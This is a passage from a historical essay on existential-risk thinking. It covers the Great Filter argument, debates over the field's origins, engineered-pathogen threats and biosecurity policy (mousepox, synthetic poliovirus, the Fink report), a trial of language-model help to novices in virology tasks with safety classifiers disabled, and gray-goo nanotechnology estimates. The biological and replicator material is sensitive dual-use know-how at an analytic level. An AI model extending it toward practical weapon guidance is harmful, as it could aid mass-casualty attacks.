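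If the design is sound, nobody can dismiss the danger as physically impossible, but nobody can tell from the design when, or whether, anyone will build the machine. Bostrom wrote that if strong nanotechnology was compatible with physics, the only problem left was how to make the first nanomachines without nanomachines to make them with. That may well be the hardest problem. A few years earlier IBM had made the news by spelling out its name with 35 xenon atoms, which is a long way from making a machine that can build other machines. An engineer may also have overlooked something, such as an unwanted chemical reaction that jams the moving parts, and no experiment on the whole machine can expose the mistake until somebody builds it. Arguing from a possible machine to a catastrophe also requires premises that don't follow from physics. When Bostrom considered nanotechnological weapons, he appealed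 to terrorists, "empowered mad individuals" and standoffs like the Cold War.

Hanson's argument is the strangest, because it concerns dangers but mentions no particular technology. Hanson (1998) noted in *The Great Filter* that space near us seems dead. Any given piece of dead matter must therefore have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to a civilisation that expands through the universe. The Great Filter is whatever makes that chance so low.

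Bostrom put the number of habitable planets at perhaps 10¹⁰ in our galaxy and 10²⁰ in the visible universe. A civilisation a few centuries ahead of ours might send a self-copying probe to another star, and the copies would travel on from there. At, say, a tenth of the speed of light, the probes could cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in about a million years, plus the time spent copying. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so if even one civilisation in it had done this long ago, its probes should have reached us.

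A planet has to get as far as a civilisation like ours, and then the civilisation has to spread:

chance of both = chance of getting this far × chance of spreading from here.

If none of 10²⁰ planets has both reached our stage and gone on to spread, the probability of doing both is probably not much more than 10⁻²⁰. If only one planet in 10²⁰ ever reaches our stage, spreading from here may be easy, and our prospects are good. But if one planet in a thousand reaches it, the chance of spreading from here is only about 10⁻¹⁷, and practically every civilisation at our stage fails. The figure that alarmed Hanson in 1996, one chance in 10²⁰, is the extreme case in which the whole filter lies ahead.

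This makes discoveries about simple life unexpectedly important. In 1996 NASA announced possible traces of life in a meteorite from Mars, though scientists soon disagreed about them. Bostrom pointed out that if life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun on a great many others. The start of life could then no longer account for much of the filter, and a filter ahead of us would become more likely. He also looked for clues in the pace of evolution. Humanlike apes became civilised humans in only about two million years, which suggests that the step was easy. Some earlier steps took far longer, but that may have been only because the air did not yet contain enough oxygen.

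Much of this argument rests on guesses. The number 10²⁰ includes planets so distant that colonists from them might not have had time to reach us, and if we count only our own galaxy, the filter shrinks to about one in 10¹⁰. Nobody knows how likely life is to begin, so the whole filter could be at that step. A filter ahead of us would also have to stop almost every civilisation. If ten billion civilisations reached our stage and 99.9999% of them destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left, and a single probe from one of them might be enough. The filter would not have to be a disaster, either. Bostrom suggested that superintelligent advisers might lead every advanced civilisation to the same good reason not to expand. He acknowledged that his reasoning was "very speculative and flaky", which was part of why it would seem so to readers.

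At best, then, the Great Filter is a reason to look for dangers, but it does not identify them. Hanson had to refer his readers to Leslie's book for specific disasters. Bostrom found a candidate by combining the filter with Drexler's engineering. Strong nanotechnology might soon give a civilisation the self-copying probes it needs to spread, but it might also be so dangerous that practically every civilisation that invents it destroys itself. This conclusion has the weaknesses of both arguments, since it requires that the assembler can be built and that the filter lies ahead of us.

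### Rival explanations

Historians of the field disagree about why this happened. Beard and Torres divide the research into three "waves", which are sets of ideas and methods rather than separate groups of people. The first was transhumanist and utilitarian. The second grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement of people who use reason and evidence to do as much good as they can, and with longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are one of the most important considerations in ethics. Researchers in the third wave study global systems and are less interested in ethics.

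On this account, values explain the turn. Total utilitarians hold that we should increase the total amount of well-being in the universe, partly by creating more people with good lives. How bad extinction would be then depends on how many people might have lived. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom conjectured that our supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, or 10²³ people per century in total. He estimated 10³⁸ per century if computers ran simulated minds instead. Transhumanists added that these lives might be far better than ours. But such a future depends on technologies that might also prevent it, so anyone who wants it has to learn how to develop them safely. Beard and Torres conclude that people who concentrated on the benefits of these technologies in the late 1990s gradually came to see the harms.

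The mailing list supports the transhumanist half of this explanation better than the utilitarian half. Hanson wrote that the prospect was terrifying for an extropian. But his message contains no arithmetic about unborn people, and in 1997 Bostrom guessed that much of what we need to understand about the future does not depend on which long-term goals we adopt. The famous calculations about unborn people came six years later, and not all utilitarians accept the reasoning behind them. The philosopher Jan Narveson favoured making existing people happy but was neutral about creating additional happy people. Values alone also don't explain why futurists came to study danger. Kurzweil wanted much the same future as Hanson, but Beard and Torres call Kurzweil's kind of transhumanism conspicuously optimistic.

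Torres's own book, *Human Extinction*, gives more weight to what people believed could kill them. Torres defines an "existential mood" as a period in which people broadly agree on whether and how humanity could die out, and counts five in Western history. The last began around the turn of the millennium, when the worst dangers seemed to lie ahead. Beard and Torres describe several discoveries that could change such a mood. In the early 1850s physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, which led writers to imagine a frozen Earth. Nuclear weapons came a century later. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs, and the crater identified in Mexico in 1990 persuaded most scientists that global catastrophes do happen. If beliefs like these drove the turn, people with no wish to become posthuman should also have begun to worry, and some did,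 including Leslie and Rees.

Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) goes back further, treating the fear of extinction as a discovery that began in the Enlightenment. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper 2021), a hostile review in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, summarises the thesis. People learned from science and philosophy that nothing guarantees human survival and that the cosmos may contain no other minds, so we alone can secure our future. The Great Filter fits this account, since Hanson began with the lack of any sign of life elsewhere. But a discovery that took two centuries does not explain why the lists of dangers appeared when they did, or why a small mailing list was among the places where people discussed them.

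### A troubling lineage?

Harper thinks that Moynihan left out the most important predecessors. The word "eugenics" does not appear in Moynihan's 424-page book, although several of the British writers who feared extinction between the wars were eugenicists. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from the higher birth rate of "the less desirable members of the population". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself. Harper argues that anyone who hopes to save the species by improving it should know that eugenicists once hoped to do the same. He does not call present-day researchers villains, and he thinks that one of Torres's attacks on Bostrom was hyperbolic.

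There is some evidence of continuity. Bostrom's 2002 paper has an entry on "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that people might evolve to be less intelligent because the less intelligent have more children, though he expected other developments to make it irrelevant. But a shared fear doesn't show that one group learned it from the other. The 1997 essay's bibliography has more than 50 items, none by a eugenicist whom Harper discusses. Bostrom cited Drexler, Hanson, Leslie and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) does include Haldane and Huxley in the movement's ancestry, but people often choose their intellectual ancestors in retrospect.

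Another criticism concerns what the new field counts as an existential risk. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods point out that a genocide does not qualify under Bostrom's definition, because the rest of humanity survives. Bostrom used the destruction of several Native American peoples to illustrate a lesser category of risk. Schuster and Woods find this callous, and also wrong on Bostrom's own terms, because those who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth, which would permanently curtail humanity's potential. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecological collapse and displacement that others fear from climate change.

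Schuster and Woods also question whether the subject was really neglected. In 2013 Bostrom complained that Scopus, a database of academic papers, held 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide. In another database, JSTOR, "human extinction" returned 66,809 results, more than genocide did, probably because the search also caught texts where the two words appear separately. The Scopus figure for genocide is better evidence, because it shows that how neglected a subject looks depends on how it is defined, and Bostrom had chosen the definition he used.

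A defender can reply that a definition only sorts outcomes, without determining which deserve attention. A researcher may define extinction narrowly and still give most of her money to prevent genocide. But Bostrom also offered altruists a rule of thumb, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. Anyone who follows it strictly will put a small reduction in the chance of extinction ahead of preventing a genocide that humanity would survive. Schuster and Woods's objection is therefore much stronger against the rule than against the definition.

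Torres later made a broader attack, coining the acronym TESCREAL with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls the bundle "profoundly dangerous". Brennan agrees that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they quarrel, such as that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan complains that Torres writes as though anyone who accepts one of these ideas accepts them all, when many people worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also denies that concern for future people is unique to these groups, since most of the harm from climate change will fall on people who do not exist yet. Brennan thinks the disagreement is mainly about facts rather than philosophy, because anyone who thinks AI might cause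 extinction in 30 years will worry about it.

That seems right about a disaster that would kill everyone now alive, which would be terrible on almost any moral view. It fits the origins of the field less well. Hanson was frightened by the prospect that humanity had only a tiny chance of spreading through the universe, and a person who has never wanted humanity to spread has little reason to share that fear.

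### What would decide between them

The rival accounts are not fully independent. Torres co-wrote the one about waves, wrote the one about moods and helped coin the acronym, so agreement among these three sources should not count as three separate confirmations. Torres was also a longtermist philosopher before coming to regard longtermism as harmful.

Messages with fixed dates are better evidence than histories written afterwards, and they count against the idea that transhumanists took up danger mainly to look respectable. In September 1996, Hanson urged the Extropians to search for disasters, nearly two years before the question about dangers entered the FAQ and three years before Sandberg worried about seeming naive. The Foresight Institute is older still, so part of the change in the late 1990s was that a concern with one technology spread to many. Essays on personal web pages need more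 care because they could be revised. Bostrom revised *Predictions from Philosophy?* in October 1997 and again in September 1998, so the surviving text could include thoughts about extinction that he did not have in April 1997. He dates the World Transhumanist Association to 1997 in the revised essay but to 1998 in his own announcement.

Citations and acknowledgements could help show whether the concern came from transhumanist values or from new knowledge. If it came from the values, the earliest lists of dangers should have appeared inside the movement and been picked up by outsiders later. But Hanson took his list from Leslie, who was an outsider. Bostrom thanked Leslie for discussions and comments in the same paragraph as Drexler, Hanson and Sandberg, so the two circles were in touch by 1997 or 1998. A historian still needs to know whom Leslie had read. If he reached his list without the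 futurists, that would favour Torres's account of moods or Moynihan's account of a long discovery. If he took the newer technologies on it from Drexler, the enthusiasts would deserve more of the credit.

Testing Harper's lineage would take a different search, through the list archives of the early 1990s, for members who had read Haldane or Huxley on extinction and drew on them when writing about risk. A separate search could show whether the optimists who shared Hanson's hopes knew the argument for a filter ahead of us. If they knew it and stayed optimistic, they differed from the others in how they judged the evidence. If they did not, the argument itself may have done more than anyone's values to turn the others' attention to danger.

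## Biotechnology as an emerging threat

The threat from biotechnology was easier to imagine than the others at the top of the futurists' lists. Epidemics had killed people throughout history, and several governments had tried to turn disease into a weapon, whereas nobody had built a molecular assembler or a superintelligence. But no deliberately altered pathogen had ever caused an epidemic.

### Epidemics, weapons programmes and cults

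Steven Block (2001) estimated in *The Growing Threat of Biological Weapons*, an *American Scientist* article, that smallpox had killed, crippled, blinded or disfigured a tenth of all the people who had ever lived. The Black Death killed nearly a third of western Europe's people in about three years, and the influenza of 1918 killed more people than the First World War.

Deliberate attacks had done far less harm. Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. It also repeatedly spread plague in China, where at least 700 people reportedly died of it, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed about 100 people downwind. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the real cause only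 in 1992.

Small groups had done even less. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella to keep voters away from a local election. More than 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and about a dozen members with biological training. It reportedly tried at least nine times in five years to attack people with biological agents and failed every time, before it turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

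Past cases gave assessors some evidence about natural pandemics and clumsy biological attacks, but they don't show how likely an engineered pandemic is, so the case for worrying about one rested on argument.

### Why small groups might become more dangerous

The argument starts from the fact that pathogens copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but each person who catches a contagious disease may give it to others. If everyone infects two more people, a single case leads to more than a billion new ones in the thirtieth round of infection, though real epidemics slow down as people recover, become immune or keep apart. If every ten people infect only nine more, a single case leads to an average of ten cases, including the first, before the chain dies out. A pathogen used as a weapon can therefore multiply inside its victims without starting an epidemic. Anthrax, the agent most weapons programmes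 favoured, rarely passes between people, so an anthrax attack would mostly harm those directly exposed to it, as a bomb does.

Contagion is a drawback for a state at war because the disease can spread to its own troops. Soviet forces may have infected German troops with tularemia, a bacterial disease, at Stalingrad in 1942. The outbreak spread to both armies and caused more than 100,000 cases. An uncontrollable epidemic would suit only an attacker who did not care who died, and Torres was probably right that such attackers are rare.

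The next premise is that making such weapons takes less and less skill and money. This worry is older than genetic engineering. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 partly, according to the National Research Council, because it was pioneering a technology that others could easily duplicate. Genetic engineering made the worry more pressing. By the early 2000s even high-school students routinely did experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. American universities awarded 6,526 doctorates in the biological and agricultural sciences in 2001. Governments can guard the rare materials that nuclear weapons require, but the council thought it futile to try to restrict access to pathogens and biotechnology in the same way.

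Many people concluded from these premises that small groups might soon be able to kill on a scale once possible only for states. President Bush said in 2002 that even "weak states and small groups could attain a catastrophic power", and the computer scientist Bill Joy had already extended the argument to nanotechnology and robotics. Bostrom feared that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might create a doomsday virus. He ranked an engineered pathogen fifth among the possible causes of sudden extinction and natural disease ninth, although natural disease had killed people for millennia and engineered pathogens had no such record.

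A student who can alter a harmless microbe cannot necessarily make a dangerous one more dangerous, and someone who can do that may still be unable to produce it in quantity or spread it. The National Research Council observed that evolution has already adapted pathogens to their way of life, so they may be hard to improve. But evolution also tends to limit how deadly a disease becomes, because a pathogen that kills all its hosts dies out too, and a person designing a weapon does not face that limit. In Singer's terms, cheaper biotechnology would raise a group's capability without changing its intent, and the main dispute was over how large the increase would be.

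### How the concern formed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued into the early 1990s. By then more than 60,000 people had worked on research, production and stockpiling, and the stocks included hundreds of tons of anthrax spores. Much of what the public learned came from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency that ran much of the programme. He had defected to the United States, and his memoir appeared in 1999.

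Block relates that Alibek supervised as many as 32,000 people and reported that secret work on smallpox weapons continued until at least 1992. This was alarming because the World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and few Americans were still immune. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus, and Alibek's account made Block wonder how much existed elsewhere. The disclosures were strong evidence that a treaty without inspections could not restrain a determined state, but much weaker evidence that a dozen people could do what a programme with 60,000 staff had done.

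In the summer of 1997 JASON, a group of mainly academic scientists who advise the American government, studied what genetic engineering might add to biological weapons. Block, a Stanford biologist and JASON member, described the study in his article. The study considered several broad classes of engineered pathogen, some possible at the time and others still some way off. Block found the prospects sobering, though he remarked that some of the more exotic ideas seemed superfluous when the existing agents were already so dangerous.

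Block thought claims that almost anyone could make such weapons in a garage were exaggerated. He still expected the terrorist threat to get worse, but admitted that this was an opinion, because he considered quantitative risk assessment "a practical impossibility". The probability is very small, the possible death toll is very large, and both are highly uncertain. As an invented example, if the annual chance of a successful attack were between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and an attack would kill between one million and 100 million people, the expected loss would be anywhere from ten to 100,000 deaths a year. Asteroid researchers could use craters to narrow their estimates, but Block had no comparable evidence.

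In his article, published at the start of 2001, Block warned that even a haphazard anthrax attack with only a handful of cases could cause great fear and disruption. Later that year someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists. *Dual-use decision making* recounts that 22 people were infected and five of them died. The attack had much the effect Block had predicted.

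However, the letters did not show that a novice could carry out such an attack. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, government statements pointed to an American-based microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. If so, the attacker already had training and access that other people lacked. Better laboratory security would be a sensible response to such a person, but the public also began to ask whether it could trust scientists.

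### Mousepox and poliovirus

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published an experiment by Australian researchers who had altered the mousepox virus in the hope of making mice infertile and so controlling mouse plagues. Instead, the altered virus killed many mice, including genetically resistant mice and mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Bostrom puts the death rate among vaccinated mice at 50%, while *Dual-use decision making* puts it at 100%, and at 60% among genetically resistant mice.

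Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, for which there was a vaccine but no cure. People feared that a similar change to the smallpox virus might make the vaccine ineffective, though the experiment did not show that it would. Bostrom was also troubled by how openly the researchers had published. He could not see how an open field could stop dangerous information from spreading, even when the danger was grave.

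The researchers had consulted colleagues about whether to submit the paper, and the journal's reviewers and editors had raised no concern about misuse. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government, which worried about mistakes as well as terrorism, thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make such a change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

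The National Research Council also defended publication, with two arguments that are hard to reconcile. It argued that the paper was of little help to an attacker, because scientists could have predicted from earlier work that the virus would become more virulent. It also argued that the paper alerted scientists to a danger for which they could now prepare. But if the result was already predictable, it could hardly have alerted defenders. The effect on vaccinated mice was the surprising finding, and both attackers and defenders could learn from it. Publication was therefore justified only if defenders were likely to make more use of the paper than attackers, which the council had good reason to believe but could not measure.

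In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus without starting from an existing virus, using its known genetic sequence and DNA bought from commercial suppliers. Mice injected with the virus became paralysed or died. Governments had hoped to control the most dangerous viruses by guarding the laboratories that held them, but this would no longer be enough if scientists could recreate a virus from its genetic sequence.

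The news coverage suggested that anyone could now make any virus from mail-order chemicals. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a resolution criticising the decision to publish, but it did not pass. Many scientists thought the experiment neither new nor threatening. Virologists had known since 1981 that a DNA copy of the poliovirus genome could give rise to live virus. The Stony Brook method was also very laborious, and the virus it produced was considerably weaker than natural strains. Even so, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains, the study changed the policy debate because the researchers had not needed a live virus to start from. That removed one obstacle, though the study did not show that the remaining ones were small.

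### The Fink report

In October 2003 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink released a report, usually called the Fink report (Congressional Research Service, 2006), on how to prevent the misuse of biological research. Its central proposal was to review seven kinds of experiment before they began: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resist treatment, increase its virulence, help it spread, change which species it infects, hide it from diagnostic tests, or turn it into a weapon.

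The National Research Council wanted to build on an existing system. In 1975, scientists discussed the safety of the new gene-splicing techniques at the Asilomar conference in California, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. About 400 local biosafety committees now reviewed such work. Under the proposal, researchers would state on the usual form whether their project fell into one of the seven classes, and the local committee would refer difficult cases to a national one. Scientists and journals, rather than the government, would decide what to publish. Fink told reporters that "vigilant self-governance is the goal", according to CIDRAP's *To block terrorists, panel calls for more screening of research*.

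The Arms Control Association's *National Academy of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research* summarises the other recommendations: educate biologists about misuse, create a national advisory board, rely on existing laws to secure dangerous pathogens, improve contact between biologists and security agencies, and set up an international forum. The committee thought it impractical to monitor everyone with the relevant training, because ordinary university courses taught so much of it.

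The mousepox experiment is a good test of this scheme. The researchers were trying to make mice infertile, and if they had not foreseen the effect on vaccinated animals, they might truthfully have said that their project raised no concern. A careful local committee might have known the earlier work and asked about it. But the researchers were in Australia, where American rules did not apply, and the committee that proposed the scheme warned that it would give little protection unless other countries adopted a similar one.

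Unlike the futurists, Fink's committee considered only microbes, and only experiments that were already feasible or that it expected to become feasible soon. It tried to avoid improbable scenarios and thought it unwise to look too far ahead in a field that was changing so fast. Its narrower list would miss more dangers than Bostrom's, but a biosafety committee could use it to judge a research proposal.

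Experience with gene splicing supported this caution. In the 1970s, some scientists feared that the technique would accidentally create virulent microbes, but by 2004 there were no reported cases of disease from recombinant microorganisms, despite decades of widespread use. This is one of the few emerging risks to have acquired a track record, and it proved much smaller than feared. However, the record covers accidents and is of little use for judging the risk of deliberate misuse.

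The government created the advisory board in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and it first met on 30 June 2005, according to its minutes (NSABB 2005). A later National Academies committee called for a broader view of the "threat spectrum". The seven classes did not settle which experiments needed scrutiny. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded that the concept of dual use had failed to identify such research clearly. They argued that people had largely ignored the concept until a dispute broke out over experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, and that the debate had since moved largely from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety.

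### How much skill does it take?

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons, have questioned the premise that making such weapons requires less skill than it used to. They stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, often alongside someone who already has it, and struggle to put into words. A published genome or a cheaper machine does not supply this skill.

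Vogel interviewed the scientists who had made the poliovirus. As *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* recounts, she found that a crucial step depended on craft-like techniques and was among the hardest parts of the work, although the published protocols did not indicate this. Aum Shinrikyo's failures fit her argument, since the cult had money and trained members but could not produce an effective weapon. The American and Soviet programmes had far greater resources but still needed years to solve the problems of production and delivery.

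The tacit-knowledge objection is much stronger for lone amateurs than for trained insiders, who already have that knowledge. It also holds better for the present than for the future, because a company may turn a difficult technique into a kit or a service, and an adviser who is always available may help a beginner recover from mistakes. Large language models have made it easier to test whether such an adviser helps.

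Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

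The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

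People with models did slightly better on other measures. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8% of those with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, having seen how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

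Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect from Vogel's argument, since a video can show manual technique. But not all the results support her argument. Experts had expected novices to find cell culture hard because students normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet taught themselves. The models also often failed at tasks that can be explained in writing, such as analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials. A better model could correct these errors even if the user's manual skill did not improve.

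The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, which made the work easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. However, the trial may have understated the danger because the participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and those models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology models have since reduced the kind of errors that held the novices back, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders, but the funders had no authority over the design.

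In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do with only the internet and how much the models would help.

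## Molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed that engineers would one day build machines that copy themselves as pathogens do, and warned that such machines might destroy life on Earth. He called the field "nanotechnology", but most people now use that word for materials with very small features, such as the fine particles in some sunscreens. People who mean Drexler's idea therefore usually say "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing".

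### Assemblers and replicators

The basic machine in Drexler's proposal is the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description of a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, some for energy and others for building material. A device behind the arm reads instructions from a tape, a long molecule whose bumps work like the holes in punched paper, and the arm adds a few atoms at a time to the unfinished product. Drexler assumed that the arm could place a million atoms a second, because a fast enzyme processes almost that many molecules in the same time.

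Even at a million atoms a second, a single assembler arm would be too slow to be useful to a manufacturer. It would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. A replicator would combine several arms with a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated the total at less than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

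Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. If every machine makes one copy in each period, the population doubles 36 times:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion machines.

If only the original machine made copies, there would be 37 machines. Drexler calculated that the doubling population would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, though he added that the chemicals would have run out long before then.

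Drexler's calculation imagines replicators floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. It assumes that every new machine has raw material and energy within reach, that waste heat escapes, that the machines never get in each other's way, and that copying never slows down. A replicator in the wild would have to take apart wood and living tissue, collect the scarcer elements it needed, and get its energy from whatever it consumed. The calculation shows how fast a population would grow if nothing held it back, but it doesn't estimate how soon such constraints would slow the growth.

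Drexler named two dangers. The first, which became known as gray goo, was an accident in which tough artificial "bacteria" escaped, spread like pollen and "reduce[d] the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The second was deliberate use, since a government with replicators could quickly build a huge arsenal or design the replicators themselves as weapons. Torres calls the first danger error and the second terror. Careful design can prevent an accident, but not deliberate misuse.

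Drexler thought the technology was inevitable. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), he believed building assemblers would take a large engineering project like the Moon landing, but no new science.

### How fast could gray goo spread?

Gray goo had gone 14 years without a systematic risk assessment when Robert Freitas attempted the first in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem, and "biovorous" machines feed on living things. Freitas was a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, and was sympathetic to Drexler's proposal. He assumed that replicators could exist and asked what would slow them down.

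Robert Freitas estimated that the smallest machine able to live off natural material would need about 70 million atoms and would take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If copying time were the only limit, the descendants of one such machine could use up the carbon in every living thing in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Wind blowing at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread the machines around the world from a single site. Someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance would slow an accidental release much more than a deliberate one. A shortage of raw materials might slow both. Drexler's published designs contain a far higher proportion of sulphur than living things or rocks do, and Freitas calculated that gathering enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, at least for those early designs.

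Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Machines that build faster also give off heat faster, and the Earth can lose the extra heat only by radiating it into space, which it does more strongly as it warms. In Freitas's simplified model, the Earth radiates as much energy as it receives from the Sun at 281 kelvins, or about 8°C. At 285 kelvins it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, so this is the most power the machines can give off if they are to warm the planet by no more than 4°C. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that ordinary, wasteful designs would release 100 million joules per kilogram. He multiplied this by the mass of all living things, 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, as an estimate of the heat from the last doubling, when the machines are most numerous. The last doubling then takes at least

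5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Faster machines would make the planet hotter. Converted from seconds, Freitas's estimates for the last doubling are as follows.

| Warming | Wasteful machines (100 million joules per kg) | Extremely efficient machines (100,000 joules per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 19°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
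| To the boiling point of water | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that gray goo would be detectable. He thought that climatologists would immediately notice a warming of about 4°C. Machines slow enough to stay near that threshold would leave 20 months to mount a defence, and faster ones would be detected sooner as hot spots. Machines slow enough to escape thermal detection would need many years to do their damage. People could still find them by sampling soil and seawater, and plants might grow back about as fast as the machines consumed them.

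The figure of 20 months is less certain than it looks. Freitas counted heat for every kilogram of living matter, although only about 23% of that matter is carbon and the finished machines could weigh little more than the carbon in them. Counting only the machines' mass would shorten the last doubling to about five months. The machines' efficiency matters far more, as the right-hand column shows. Drexler claimed that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory release a thousand times less heat, which would shrink the warning time to hours. Freitas replied that nobody knew of a design that could do this, and that early nanotechnology was unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes, which had been evolving for eons. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody had a working design at any efficiency.

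He also considered "gray dust", airborne replicators that would not touch the biosphere until it was too late. They would build copies of themselves from atmospheric gases and run on sunlight. Starting from a single machine, they could blot out the Sun in two days, with three and a half hours between the first 1% of dimming and complete darkness. Freitas hoped that dust monitors would detect them much earlier, and pointed out that their growth would slow once they began to shade one another. As a defence, he proposed launching robots that could not copy themselves from a million sites, with 88 kilograms at each, to drag fine nets through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The defenders would need mature nanotechnology, with the robots already built and in place.

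Freitas thought gray goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would take long, deliberate work. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, and long-term research into countermeasures.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to a futurist mailing list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, but had several concerns about the paper. A respondent raised the more basic objection that long before anyone could release replicators into the biosphere, armies would have jet fighters made of diamond-like material, and then mass-produced nuclear weapons. The respondent argued that even if Freitas was right in every detail, he had not shown that there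 was a safe path to nanotechnology. This seems correct, because Freitas's limits apply to replicators that consume the biosphere, and a factory could make missiles without warming the planet by even a fraction of a degree.

### The Foresight Guidelines

While Freitas worked out how to detect replicators in the wild, the Foresight Institute tried to stop anyone from building replicators that could survive there. In February 1999 it brought twelve people, including Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, to Monterey, California, to draft rules for developers. Freitas reviewed the draft. Bill Joy, who had just published a widely read warning about nanotechnology, was invited to another session in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

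The central rule of the resulting guidelines forbids artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines list several ways to prevent such copying. A machine might depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it stops working if it escapes. It might carry no instructions of its own and receive each command by broadcast, so that switching off the transmitter stops it. Its builders might also give it a termination date.

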